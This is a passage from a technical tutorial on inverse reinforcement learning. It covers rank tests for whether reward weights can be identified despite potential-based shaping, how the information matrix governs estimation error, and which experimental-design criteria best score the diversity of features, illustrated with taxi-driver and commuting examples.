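where [Φ, B] is the two matrices side by side. The number of dimensions that two spans share is the sum of their ranks minus their joint rank, so the condition holds when the features and the shaping terms have only the zero reward in common.

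This determines the reward of every state and action, but determining the weights also requires the columns of Φ to be linearly independent, because otherwise different weights give the same reward. The rank of B is always n when γ is below 1. If a potential gave a zero shaping term everywhere, its largest absolute value would be at most γ times itself, so the potential would have to be zero. The weights are therefore determined if and only if the joint rank is d + n.

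With all three features, Φ has rank 3 and B has rank 2, but the joint rank is 4 rather than 5, so one direction is lost even though the features are linearly independent. The progress column and the R column of B sum to zero, so the lost direction is (0, 0, 1), the weight on progress alone.

With only "in R" and "moved", the individual ranks are both 2 and the joint rank is 4, so we can identify both weights. The equation for staying at L is −0.1V(L) = −0.927, which gives V(L) = 9.27. The other three equations then give V(R) = 10.85 and the true weights, 1 and −1.

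### Combinations that amount to shaping

No third feature could have passed the rank test in this example, because four equations can determine at most four unknowns, and the two values are already two of them. In general, one environment with n states and k actions per state can identify at most n(k − 1) weights.

Features that pass the test separately can also fail it together. Suppose we had forgotten the discount when defining progress, so the feature was 1 for moving from L to R, −1 for moving back and 0 for staying. This feature is not a shaping term at γ = 0.9, and we could identify its weight if it were the only feature. We could also identify the weight on being in R if that were the only feature. But with both in the model, their columns and the two columns of B have a joint rank of 3 instead of 4.

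The lost direction adds 1 to the weight on being in R and subtracts 9 from the weight on undiscounted progress. A driver who enters R and stays there gains 1 in every later period, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at the time of the move. The penalty of 9 on entry cancels this gain, and a driver who leaves gets the 9 back but loses the later gains. We can therefore learn the sum of nine times the first weight and the second weight, but neither weight separately. The same problem arises when a designer gives a robot both a bonus for reaching a place and a reward for each moment it spends there.

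Constant rewards are another common case. At γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward. So if any combination of features has the same value for every state and action, its weight can't be identified. This always happens when each state has its own indicator feature. In an endless task, setting one indicator's weight to zero fixes this, as it did for the types of route, provided the constant is the only direction that can't be identified.

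### Running the test

1. List every state and action that the expert can reach, and build Φ and B with a row for each. If a feature depends on the next state, use its expected value.
2. Find the null vectors of the joint matrix with an SVD, scaling the columns as for a single choice. Each null vector has d entries for the weights followed by n entries for the potential.
3. Read the lost direction from the first d entries. The other entries show the potential that imitates it.

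In the taxi example, the only null vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), so a unit of weight on progress cancels the effect of a unit of potential at R.

Long-run feature totals are easier to use when there are many states. We choose a policy that takes every action with positive probability, such as the random one, and compute the total of each feature after each action. In each state, we subtract the totals for a reference action from those for the others, then stack the differences in a matrix D. The weights are identifiable if and only if D has rank d. D has only d columns, however many states there are, and we can compute each feature's totals separately.

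This works because a shaping term has the same long-run total, −η(s), for every action in state s, whatever the policy. Conversely, if some combination of features has the same long-run total, W(s), for every action in each state s, then its value for a single step must be W(s) − γE[W(s′)], which is a shaping term. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this equivalence for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

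However, we can't calculate the log-odds by multiplying D by the weights, as we could for a single choice, because the expert's Q includes the entropy bonus and depends on the expert's future policy, which itself depends on the weights. We can use D computed under the random policy to find which directions are lost, but not to find the weights themselves.

When γ is zero, the long-run totals are just the features of the current action, and D becomes the difference matrix for one-off choices. The columns of B are then indicators for the states. "In R" is one of these indicators, so we can't learn its weight from a driver who ignores the future.

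### States the expert never reaches

The test can pass wrongly if it includes states that the expert never visits. Suppose the city has a third rank, X. The driver never starts there and can't reach it from L or R, but a driver at X could stay or move to L. If we add a feature for being at X to "in R" and "moved", and include X's two rows, the joint rank is 6. This equals three features plus three states, so the test passes. But we can't learn anything about X from records of the driver's behaviour. If we delete X's two rows, the new feature's column is all zeros and the test correctly fails.

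For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on states and actions that the expert never reaches. In their 2023 result, they rule out these arbitrary changes by assuming that some policy visits every state and action. A noisy expert sometimes takes each available action, so it reaches every state that any policy can reach from the same start.

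Cao and colleagues consider a single, endless trajectory and require that the expert can get from every state to every other. Otherwise, the expert might visit a state only a few times, and we could not estimate its policy there. If we instead observe many separate trajectories from the same starting distribution, each state only needs to be reachable from the start.

A state may also be reachable but so rare that it never appears in the data. Its rows belong in the test, because more data would eventually reveal the policy there. But if a weight is identifiable only because of such rows, a realistic sample may contain almost no information about it. Rerunning the test without those rows shows which weights depend on them.

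### When the task has a last step

A known final step can let us identify weights that we can't identify in an endless task. Suppose the taxi driver knows that the shift lasts a fixed number of periods. In the last period the driver has no next state to consider, so the choice depends only on that period's features. The last period contributes the rows marked "this period only" in the table of differences, and earlier periods contribute the long-run rows. Together these rows have rank 3, so we can identify all three weights. A driver who likes progress will be more willing to move to R at the end of the shift, when no later period offsets the reward.

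The general result uses a potential that can change from step to step but must be zero once the task is over. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these potentials, along with changes on unreached states and actions, account for all the remaining ambiguity. Their proof covers both finite and continuous sets of states and actions. It extends finite-case results by Cao and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues, whose *Learning true objectives* (2024) characterises identifiability with linear algebra.

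The gain in the taxi example comes from assuming that the weights and features are the same in every period. If the reward could change freely over time, each rank would have a separate potential in each period, and the ambiguity would be as large as before. A shaping term can't differ between actions in the last period, so if the reward is the same in every period, the term can't differ between actions in any earlier period either. For the two ranks, the only shaping term that meets this condition adds the same constant to every reward, and no combination of the three features is constant. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for recovering rewards that don't change over a finite horizon.

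To run the test for a task like this, we treat each combination of period and state as a separate state but give all periods the same feature columns. The final period has no next state, so its rows in B contain only the 1 for the current state. We should do this only if the expert plans around the deadline. If the driver doesn't know when the shift will end, the last period looks like any other, and we again can't recover the weight on progress.

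### Testing before collecting data

None of these matrices depends on the true weights. Φ comes from the features, and B comes from the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The starting distribution only determines which rows to include. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the null space of the information matrix H is likewise the same for every θ, because all noisy experts in the same environment reach the same states and actions, though with different frequencies. We can therefore run the test before recording any demonstrations, and change the features or the environment if it fails.

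The test doesn't use the temperature either, but if we don't know the temperature, we can identify only θ/β. The true weights do affect how much data we need, because H varies with θ along the identifiable directions.

But we do need to know the transition probabilities, a requirement that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list as a limitation in their 2023 paper. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action. Sampling error then makes the rank less reliable. A combination of features that is exactly a shaping term under the true probabilities may differ slightly from one under the estimates, so a singular value that should be zero comes out small and positive. Any singular value no larger than the likely error should count as zero. Repeating the test with several plausible sets of probabilities can show whether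 the apparent extra direction stays the same.

### Other experts and constraints

The test relies on the softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong without it, using an expert who chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. At β = 1, a noisy expert takes the better action 88% of the time, and we can recover the reward difference of 2 from those odds. If we replace the entropy bonus with a penalty on the squares of the probabilities, the expert takes the better action every time. Any difference of 1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so we learn only that the difference is at least 1.

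A binding constraint has a similar effect. In another example, a rule caps the better action at 75% of choices. The noisy expert would prefer 88%, so it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the cap would infer a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, but one who does can conclude only that the difference is at least that large. To guard against this, the full version of the rank test adds a column to B for each constraint, listing how much each state and action counts towards the limit.

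Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran the full test in a simulated grid of 36 cells with four actions. Moves had a 90% chance of reaching the intended cell, and two constraints limited how often the agent could occupy certain areas. A model with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells passed the test, while a model with a feature for each of the 36 cells failed.

Both models learned from the expert's exact long-run frequencies of visiting each state and action, so there was no sampling error. Under the original constraints, both reproduced these frequencies with total absolute errors below 0.000002. When the researchers lifted the constraints, the 20-feature model's error was below 0.000001, but the 36-feature model's error rose to 0.021.

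Each constraint applied to a set of cells, and those cells' indicators add up exactly to the constraint's column. While the constraints were binding, the 36-feature model could therefore assign extra reward to the restricted cells without changing the behaviour it predicted. Shaping can't explain this failure, because the transition probabilities and discount factor stayed the same.

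## How the spread of features sets the error in the weights

Features can pass the rank test and still give a useless estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two environments that share two states and two actions. In one environment, the actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other, only one action in one state has any effect. The pair passes a rank test for recovering the reward up to a constant, however slight that effect is. But when the effect is slight, the experts have almost no reason to prefer one action to another, so the true reward multiplied by −1 explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. A policy optimised for the negated reward then does badly in an environment where actions have more effect on the next state.

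With a limited number of demonstrations, we need to know how much the expert's behaviour changes when the weights change. The information matrix H measures this in every direction.

### The curvature of the loss

The min-max loss compares the best that any policy could do under some weights θ with what the expert earned under them:

L(θ) = J\*(θ) − θ·φ̄

Here φ̄ is the expert's average feature total, and J\*(θ) is the highest expected reward any policy can reach under θ, including the entropy bonus. We minimise the loss over the weights.

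The second term is linear in θ, so all the curvature of the loss comes from J\*, whose matrix of second derivatives is H. The same sampling error in φ̄ moves the minimum of the loss only a little along directions where the loss curves sharply, but a long way along directions where it is nearly flat. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that larger curvature means we need fewer demonstrations.

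For a single choice, J\* is β ln Σ exp(θ·φᵢ / β). Its gradient with respect to θ is the average feature vector, with each option weighted by its probability. Differentiating again gives H, which is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors under those probabilities, divided by β. We can check this on the commute, where the null direction was (2, 4, −1). Twice the minutes plus four times the toll minus the scenic kilometres is 60 for all three routes, so that combination has no variance and H is zero along that direction.

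### From curvature to feature advantages

In a Markov decision process, some of the variation in feature totals comes from the expert's choices and some from luck. H counts only the variation from choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the two using feature advantages. The feature advantage of an action is the expected feature total from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected total from following the policy from now on. Let Z be the sum of the feature advantages along a trajectory. The derivation has four steps.

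1. The slope of J\* is the expected feature total of the best policy. Changing the weights also changes which policy is best, but near a maximum, a small change of policy makes no difference to first order.
2. H is therefore the rate at which this expected total changes with the weights. It changes because some trajectories become more likely and others less. By the softmax formula, the logarithm of an action's probability is (Q − V)/β, and the derivative of Q − V with respect to the weights is the feature advantage. Adding up the steps, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability changes at the rate Z/β.
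3. When probabilities change, the average of a quantity changes at a rate equal to the average of that quantity times the rate of change of the log-probability. So H is the average of φ(τ)Zᵀ/β, where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature total.
4. The feature total equals its mean, plus Z, plus a term for luck in the starting state and the transitions. Given the current state and action, luck in the next transition averages out to zero, so the luck term is uncorrelated with Z. The mean also drops out, because Z averages zero.

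This leaves

H = E[ZZᵀ] / β

The average of ZZᵀ is the second moment of Z. Advantages at different steps are uncorrelated too, so we can compute the second moment for each step and add the results. H is also β times the Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how much information data contain about a parameter.

If the transitions are deterministic and every trajectory starts in the same state, there is no luck. Z is then just the feature total minus its mean, and

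H = Cov[φ(τ)] / β

So in this case, the information about the weights is simply the spread of feature totals across the expert's own trajectories.

When chance affects the outcome, the spread of feature totals overstates the information. Suppose a driver who barely minds how long a trip takes uses each of two roads on half of mornings, and one road takes 10 minutes longer on average. The choice of road contributes 25 to the variance of the trip's minutes, and accidents the driver can't foresee contribute 75 on either road. With β = 1, H is 25, although the total variance is 100.

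We can estimate H by simulating trajectories from the policy for our current weights and averaging ZZᵀ. According to Villin and colleagues, this takes one extra policy evaluation to compute the advantages. They write the inverse temperature as η, so their formula multiplies by η where ours divides by β.

### How fast the error falls

Fitting with the min-max loss also matches the predicted and demonstrated feature totals, so if the demonstrated average is off by a small vector e, the fitted weights are off by about H⁻¹e. This suggests measuring an error v in the weights by vᵀHv, its squared length in the H norm, which counts errors heavily in directions that affect behaviour and lightly in directions that don't. For v = H⁻¹e it equals eᵀH⁻¹e. If Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals, the average of this over samples of n trajectories is

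d\* / n, where d\* = trace(ΣH⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and d\* is called the effective dimension. With deterministic transitions, a fixed start and a correct model, Σ = βH, so d\* = βd, where d is the number of features. With three features and β = 1, the average squared error in the H norm after 100 trajectories is about 0.03. Luck makes d\* larger. In the example with accidents, d\* is 100/25 = 4 even though there is only one feature, so the min-max method needs four times as many mornings as it would without accidents.

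All this is classical theory, which holds as n grows without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for finite n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in the H norm is at most a constant times

d\* ln(1/δ) / n + B² ln²(1/δ) / (λn²)

where δ here is the tolerated chance of failure, B is a bound on the length of feature totals, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. An eigenvalue of H is the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so λ is the curvature in the flattest direction. The leading term falls as 1/n, and the other soon becomes negligible.

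The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, the weights lie in a ball of known radius, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the demonstrations are independent trajectories from one expert. It also assumes that λ is positive, but if it isn't, the result still holds for the identifiable part of the weights. If the expert doesn't fit the softmax model, the theorem still bounds the distance to the best-fitting weights, but those weights may not describe what the expert wants.

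There is also a minimum sample size. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, and a correct model, n must be at least a constant times

B²d ln(1/δ) / (βλ)

The theorem requires a minimum sample size because the curvature changes as the weights move. The proof treats H as roughly constant, which is accurate only in a small region around the target where the curvature changes by at most a factor of e. Getting the estimate into that region takes enough data. Halving λ doubles the minimum sample size. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but its bound includes an extra factor that grows with the size of the features and weights relative to the temperature.

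Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list several earlier, weaker bounds on the excess loss, which is how far the loss at the fitted weights is above its minimum. These bounds fall only as 1/√n and grow with the square of the number of steps. They include one from their own 2023 paper and one from *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023). Dividing the excess loss by 10 takes 100 times as many demonstrations under the older bounds and 10 times as many under the new one. Near the minimum, the excess loss is about half the squared error in the H norm, so the error in the weights is proportional to the square root of the excess loss. Halving that error takes 16 times as many demonstrations under the older bounds and 4 times as many under the new one. These are upper limits, so the older methods may have done better in practice than anyone had proved.

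The 2024 paper also assumed that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need this assumption, because H accounts for how often the expert visits each state. But a weight that matters only in rarely visited states makes λ small, which raises the minimum sample size.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove convergence rates for the least-squares reward consistent with the expert's policy. This reward may differ from the true reward.

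### Why a better algorithm won't help much

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. For any weights θ₀ and any neighbourhood around them, once n is large enough, every estimation method has some true weights in that neighbourhood for which its squared error in the H norm is at least a constant times βd/n, with probability at least one half. So even an observer who already knows the weights roughly can't beat this rate. The proof packs at least 8^d candidate weight vectors into a small region, far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the right one, and shows that n trajectories carry too little information to tell them apart reliably.

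With deterministic transitions, a fixed start and a correct model, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors and constants. But the constants are far apart (the lower bound's is about 0.00014), so the bounds show how the error depends on n, d and β but not how large it is. For planning, the classical average d\*/n is more useful.

When transitions are random, it may be possible to improve on the min-max loss. Maximum likelihood depends only on the expert's choices, not on how lucky the outcomes were, so it avoids the extra error from luck. In the example with accidents, it would need only a quarter as many mornings. But its loss can rise between two good sets of weights, so a search that only moves downhill could get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step task in which the loss is 1.29 at one set of weights, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them.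 The min-max loss, by contrast, is always convex (bowl-shaped). They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute. If only the starting state is random, the maximum likelihood loss is also convex, because it is then the min-max loss computed for the starting states that actually occurred.

Researchers had already used similar norms for comparison data. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves upper and lower bounds on the error in items' estimated scores, in a norm that depends on which pairs people compare. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the error of learned rewards in a norm based on the covariance of the feature differences in the data.

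### From the H norm to the weights

Near the true weights, the squared error in the H norm, divided by β, is within a constant factor of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those the fitted weights predict. This divergence measures how easily we could use data to tell the two apart. A small error in the H norm therefore means the fitted weights predict the expert's behaviour well in the environment where we observed it.

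To bound the ordinary squared error in the weights, we use the fact that vᵀHv is at least λ times the squared length of v. So

squared length of v ≤ vᵀHv / λ

Pairwise choices make the effect of λ easy to see. Li and Xu (2026) note in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that, with a linear reward, fitting such choices is logistic regression on the feature differences. If the expert takes one option with probability p and β = 1, a choice with feature difference δ contributes p(1 − p)δδᵀ to the information. When the expert is nearly indifferent, p is close to ½, so p(1 − p) is close to ¼.

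Suppose that there are two features, that their differences have mean 0 and variance 1 across the menus, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The average information per choice is then

H = ¼ × [1, ρ; ρ, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are (1 + ρ)/4 along (1, 1), where both weights rise together, and (1 − ρ)/4 along (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls. After n choices, the standard error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is 1/√(nλ), so a standard error of 0.1 takes 100/λ choices.

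| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Information per choice along (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| Information per choice along (1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Choices needed along (1, 1) | 400 | 201 |
| Choices needed along (1, −1) | 400 | 40,000 |
| Choices needed for either weight alone | 400 | 20,100 |

The features have full rank in both columns. Correlation even makes the estimate more precise along (1, 1), because the differences in the two features add up. But if the true weights are 0.1 each, then after 400 choices at ρ = 0.99 the standard error of each weight is about 0.7, which is too large for us to tell their signs.

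After those 400 choices, the average squared error in the H norm is 2/400 = 0.005 at either correlation. The ordinary squared error averages 0.02 at ρ = 0 and about 1.0 at ρ = 0.99. We can therefore infer little about the accuracy of the weights from a good fit to behaviour unless we also look at the eigenvalues.

Dividing 0.005 by the smallest eigenvalue gives a bound of 0.02 at ρ = 0, which is exactly right, but 2 at ρ = 0.99, twice the actual average. On average, each direction contributes equally to the error in the H norm, so the average ordinary squared error is the sum of 1/λᵢ over all the eigenvalues, divided by n. The bound can be too high because it treats all the error in the H norm as lying along the weakest direction. With 20 features and one very weak direction, it would be nearly 20 times too high.

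Li and Xu call bounds that depend on the smallest eigenvalue conservative for this reason. They prove that the sum of the inverse eigenvalues also sets a lower limit, up to a constant, on the ordinary squared error of any estimator, so no fitting method can avoid the error that near-dependence causes. Once there is enough data for the maximum-likelihood estimate to exist and lie near the truth, how much more data it needs to reach this limit depends on the effective rank of the inverse information matrix. The effective rank is usually defined as the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Here it is 2 at ρ = 0 and about 1 at ρ = 0.99, where nearly all the uncertainty lies in one direction.

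The worst case may also be irrelevant to what we want to know. In this example, a combination c·θ has variance cᵀH⁻¹c/n. If both features will change together in every future choice, we need only the sum of the weights, and the 201 choices may be enough. As in the rank test, the features need comparable scales before we call any direction weak.

### When the options differ too much

Larger feature differences don't always give more information, because an observer learns little from watching someone pick an obviously better option. In p(1 − p)δδᵀ, doubling δ multiplies δδᵀ by four but also moves p further from 1/2, which lowers p(1 − p).

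The table below shows this for a driver who chooses between a fast road and a slow one that differ only in time. The weight on minutes is −0.2 and β = 1.

| Minutes saved | Takes the fast road | Information per choice | Standard error after 100 choices | Chance of 100 fast choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 4.9 | 0.045 | Almost 0 |
| 12 | 92% | 11.0 | 0.030 | 0.02% |
| 25 | 99.3% | 4.2 | 0.049 | 51% |
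| 50 | 99.995% | 0.1 | 0.30 | 99.5% |

The most informative difference is about 12 minutes. At 50 minutes, the standard error is larger than the weight, and even that figure is unreliable because the formula assumes a large sample. The driver will almost certainly take the fast road all 100 times. In that case, a more negative weight always fits better, so −1 fits better than −0.2, −10 fits better still, and the likelihood has no maximum.

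Statisticians call this separation. Li and Xu point out that it can occur even when the information matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), because the matrix describes the information that choices provide on average, not what a particular sample contains. A penalty on large weights, a prior or a limit on the search region will produce a finite estimate, but as with a null direction, the choices don't determine its size. An estimate that lies at the edge of the allowed region or moves a lot when we relax the penalty is a sign of this.

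The temperature β has a similar double effect. The Fisher information from a single comparison is p(1 − p)δδᵀ/β². A less noisy expert gives us more information when the options are close, because small differences in reward then have a larger effect on the choice frequencies, but less when one option is much better, because the expert almost never chooses the other. H also changes with β, so the bound βd/n doesn't imply that a less noisy expert is always better.

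### What the expert rarely shows

The average in H is over the expert's own trajectories. When its terms are grouped by state, each state contributes the covariance of its actions' long-run feature totals, multiplied by how often the expert visits that state and divided by β. An environment with very varied options can therefore give little information if the expert seldom reaches the states where those options differ.

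In the earlier example, the bridge and the bypass both save 10 minutes, but the bridge costs $5 and the bypass $2. With the driver's true weights and β = 1, the log-odds for the bypass minus those for the bridge are therefore −3 times the toll weight, so the error in the toll weight is a third of the error in this difference.

If the driver faces both choices every morning, the standard error of the toll weight falls to 0.1 after about 104 mornings. If the driver still passes the bridge every morning but comes to the bypass on only one morning in 100, because of a diversion, reaching the same standard error takes about 5,700 mornings. Choices at the bridge give no information about the weights along the bridge's null direction, (1, 2), so the extra mornings help mainly by adding visits to the bypass.

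If the driver chooses to avoid the bypass, that choice gives some information, because it depends on the features of everything beyond it. But it is only one comparison, and it combines all those features into a single difference, so it can't replace seeing which options the driver takes there.

The same calculation shows why a list of available options can be misleading, because counting each option once would give the same feature covariance whether the driver came to the bypass every morning or once a year. To judge the data we have, we should weight each choice by how often it occurs and by p(1 − p), or equivalently compute H from trajectories simulated under the fitted weights. The fitted weights may be wrong along a weak direction, so it's worth repeating the calculation with other weights that fit nearly as well.

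## Choosing a number to score diversity

To compare two menus, two environments or two plans for collecting demonstrations, we have to reduce each information matrix H to a single number. Statisticians who plan experiments face the same problem and have a set of standard scores labelled with letters. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) covers the main ones. Most of them summarise the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of H, but they track different errors.

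| Score | Formula | Name in experimental design | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | Maximise λ_min | E-optimality | Error in the worst direction |
| Log-determinant | Maximise Σ ln λᵢ | D-optimality | Volume of the confidence region |
| Trace of the inverse | Minimise Σ 1/λᵢ | A-optimality | Average squared error in the weights |
| Condition number | Minimise λ_max/λ_min | K- or ME-optimality | Imbalance between directions |
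| Mean pairwise distance | Maximise the average length of φᵢ − φⱼ | None | No error in particular |
| Volume of the consistent cone | Minimise its volume inside the unit ball | None | Share of weights not yet ruled out, for an expert who always takes a best option |

The first three interpretations assume that β = 1 and that transitions are deterministic, so the covariance matrix of the estimated weights after n demonstrations is about H⁻¹/n. If transitions are random and we fit with the min-max loss, the covariance matrix is H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n, where Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals. In that case we should score this matrix instead.

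### What the eigenvalue scores measure

Two designs with eigenvalues (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have a determinant of 1, so their confidence regions have the same area. But the first region is a circle and the second is a long, thin ellipse, and the second design's standard error in its worst direction is 10 times the first's. The smallest eigenvalue (1 against 0.01) and the trace of the inverse (2 against about 100) both reflect this difference.

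The trace of H favours the lopsided design. Both it and the trace of H⁻¹ are about 100 for the lopsided design and 2 for the balanced one, but we want a large trace of H and a small trace of H⁻¹, so the two scores rank the designs in opposite orders. Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE*, call maximising the trace of H "pseudo-A-optimality" and complain that people keep mistaking it for A-optimality. The trace of H is easy to compute because it needs no inverse, but it can be large even when H has a null direction.

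The condition number is 1 for the balanced design and 10,000 for the lopsided one. It would also be 1 for a design with eigenvalues of (0.001, 0.001), which provides almost no information, and discarding information about the strong direction could improve it. Laky and colleagues therefore recommend pairing it with a score that rewards more information. *Constructing K-optimal designs for different Scheffé models* (2022) uses the name K-optimal for designs that minimise the condition number.

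The same paper converts determinants into a ratio that is easier to interpret. The D-efficiency of design 1 relative to design 2 is (det H₁ / det H₂)^(1/d). If it is 0.8, design 1 needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many demonstrations as design 2 to get a confidence region of the same volume.

*Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) uses statistician Jack Kiefer's family of scores, which includes three of the scores in the table. We average 1/λᵢ^k over the directions, take the k-th root, and minimise the result. Setting k = 1 gives A-optimality, letting k approach zero gives D-optimality, and letting k grow without limit gives E-optimality. A larger k gives more weight to the weakest directions.

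Differentiating the scores shows how much each one emphasizes weak directions. A small amount of extra information along a direction with eigenvalue λ improves the log-determinant in proportion to 1/λ and the trace of the inverse in proportion to 1/λ². If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, adding the information in the weak direction instead of the strong one improves the log-determinant 100 times as much and the trace 10,000 times as much. The smallest eigenvalue doesn't change when information is added only in the strong direction.

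Laky and colleagues warn that D-optimality can favour directions we already know a lot about. By their own derivative, though, adding the same amount of information raises the log-determinant more in the weak direction than in the strong one. The log-determinant depends on proportional gains, so doubling the information in the strong direction raises it as much as doubling the information in the weak one. If the available options make it easier to double the information in the strong direction, a D-optimal design may well neglect the weak one.

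D-optimality also gives a guarantee about predictions. Suppose we can divide our questions among candidate comparisons in any proportions, and each contributes δδᵀ to H. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which implies that the D-optimal division minimizes the largest value of δᵀH⁻¹δ among the candidates, and that this minimum is exactly d, the number of weights. Dividing the largest value by the number of questions gives the variance of the worst-predicted reward difference. For a noisy expert, the theorem applies after we multiply each δ by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the expert takes one of the two options.

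### What happens when we change the units

Suppose we have two plans for observing the driver. The time plan offers routes that differ mostly in travel time, and the toll plan offers routes that differ more in price. Their total information matrices are diagonal, so each weight has its own entry. The table compares the plans with time measured first in minutes and then in hours.

| | Time plan, minutes | Toll plan, minutes | Time plan, hours | Toll plan, hours |
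|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the time weight | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| Information on the toll weight | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 400 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| Trace of the inverse | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Condition number | 25 | 2.5 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Log-determinant | 15.20 | 14.73 | 7.01 | 6.54 |

The toll plan scores better on the smallest eigenvalue, the trace of the inverse and the condition number when time is measured in minutes, but the time plan scores better on all three when time is measured in hours, even though the routes and the driver are the same. The weight per hour is 60 times the weight per minute, so the information about it is 3,600 times smaller, and time becomes the weak direction under both plans.

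The log-determinant falls by 2 ln 60, or about 8.19, for both plans, so the time plan stays ahead by 0.47. This lead gives the toll plan a D-efficiency of 0.79, so it would need about 1.26 times as many mornings to match the size of the time plan's confidence region. *Optimal experimental design* notes that D-optimal designs stay optimal under any invertible linear change of the weights, which isn't true in general of the other criteria. Replacing two features, such as tolls and parking fees, with their sum and difference therefore wouldn't change which plan scores higher. But we can't use the log-determinant to compare models with different numbers of features, because their confidence regions have different dimensions.

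To use the other scores, we need units in which an error of 1 is about equally serious for every weight. One reasonable way to get them is to divide each feature by its typical difference between options in the settings where we plan to use the weights.

It's often better to score the quantity we want to know. For the driver, this might be the value of time, which is $24 an hour. Its standard error, by the usual approximation for a ratio, is $2.68 under the time plan and $2.84 under the toll plan, whichever units we use for the fit. Statisticians call a design c-optimal if it minimises the variance of one combination c·θ of the weights. Here that combination is the time weight minus 0.4 times the toll weight, with time in minutes.

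If we instead know which choices the driver will face, we can minimise trace(H⁻¹L), where L is the average of δδᵀ over those choices. This is L-optimality, and here it tracks the average squared error in the predicted reward differences. *Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) points out that such a score is independent of units only if L adapts to them. This L does, because it is built from the same features as H.

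### Why distance between options misleads

Mean pairwise distance is tempting because it needs only the feature vectors. Consider two menus with two features each:

| Menu | Mean pairwise distance | Rank of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (10, 10), (20, 20) | 18.9 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.14 | 2 |

The options on the first menu are about 17 times as far apart as those on the second, but they all lie on one line, so we can learn only the sum of the weights from them. We can learn both individual weights from the second menu.

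Limiting the range of the features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both features run from 0 to 1 and we can offer four options. We could use the four corners of the square, or put two options at (0, 0) and two at (1, 1). The mean squared distance between options is 1.33 in both cases, but the menu with duplicates has rank 1.

Mean squared distance can be large even when the features vary in only one direction, because it is proportional to the sum of the feature variances. For an expert who chooses at random, this sum is the trace of H, up to a factor set by β. Maximising mean squared distance is therefore a form of pseudo-A-optimality and has the same weakness.

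### When more spread gives less information

Even with a single feature, moving the options further apart eventually makes the choice less informative, as in the example of the fast and slow roads. With a weight of 1 and β = 1, the information δ²p(1 − p) is 0.20 at δ = 1, 0.42 at 2, 0.44 at 2.4, 0.17 at 5 and 0.005 at 10. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ·tanh(δ/2) = 2, so the peak is at δ ≈ 2.4. For other weights and temperatures, the peak is where the difference in reward is about 2.4β.

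With several features, we can keep the differences large and the answer unpredictable by letting the differences offset each other. A road that saves 50 minutes for free provides only 0.1 units of information about the weight on minutes, because the driver almost always takes it. If the same road costs $20, the gain of 10 from the time saved cancels the loss of 10 from the toll, and the driver takes it half the time. The entry of H for minutes is then 50² × ¼ = 625. This one comparison can't separate the two weights, but it measures precisely how the driver trades 50 minutes against $20.

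*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) makes the same point about choosing which pairs of language-model answers to show to human raters. A good pair has very different features but an uncertain winner. The paper compares a pair with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which tells us little about how good either player is.

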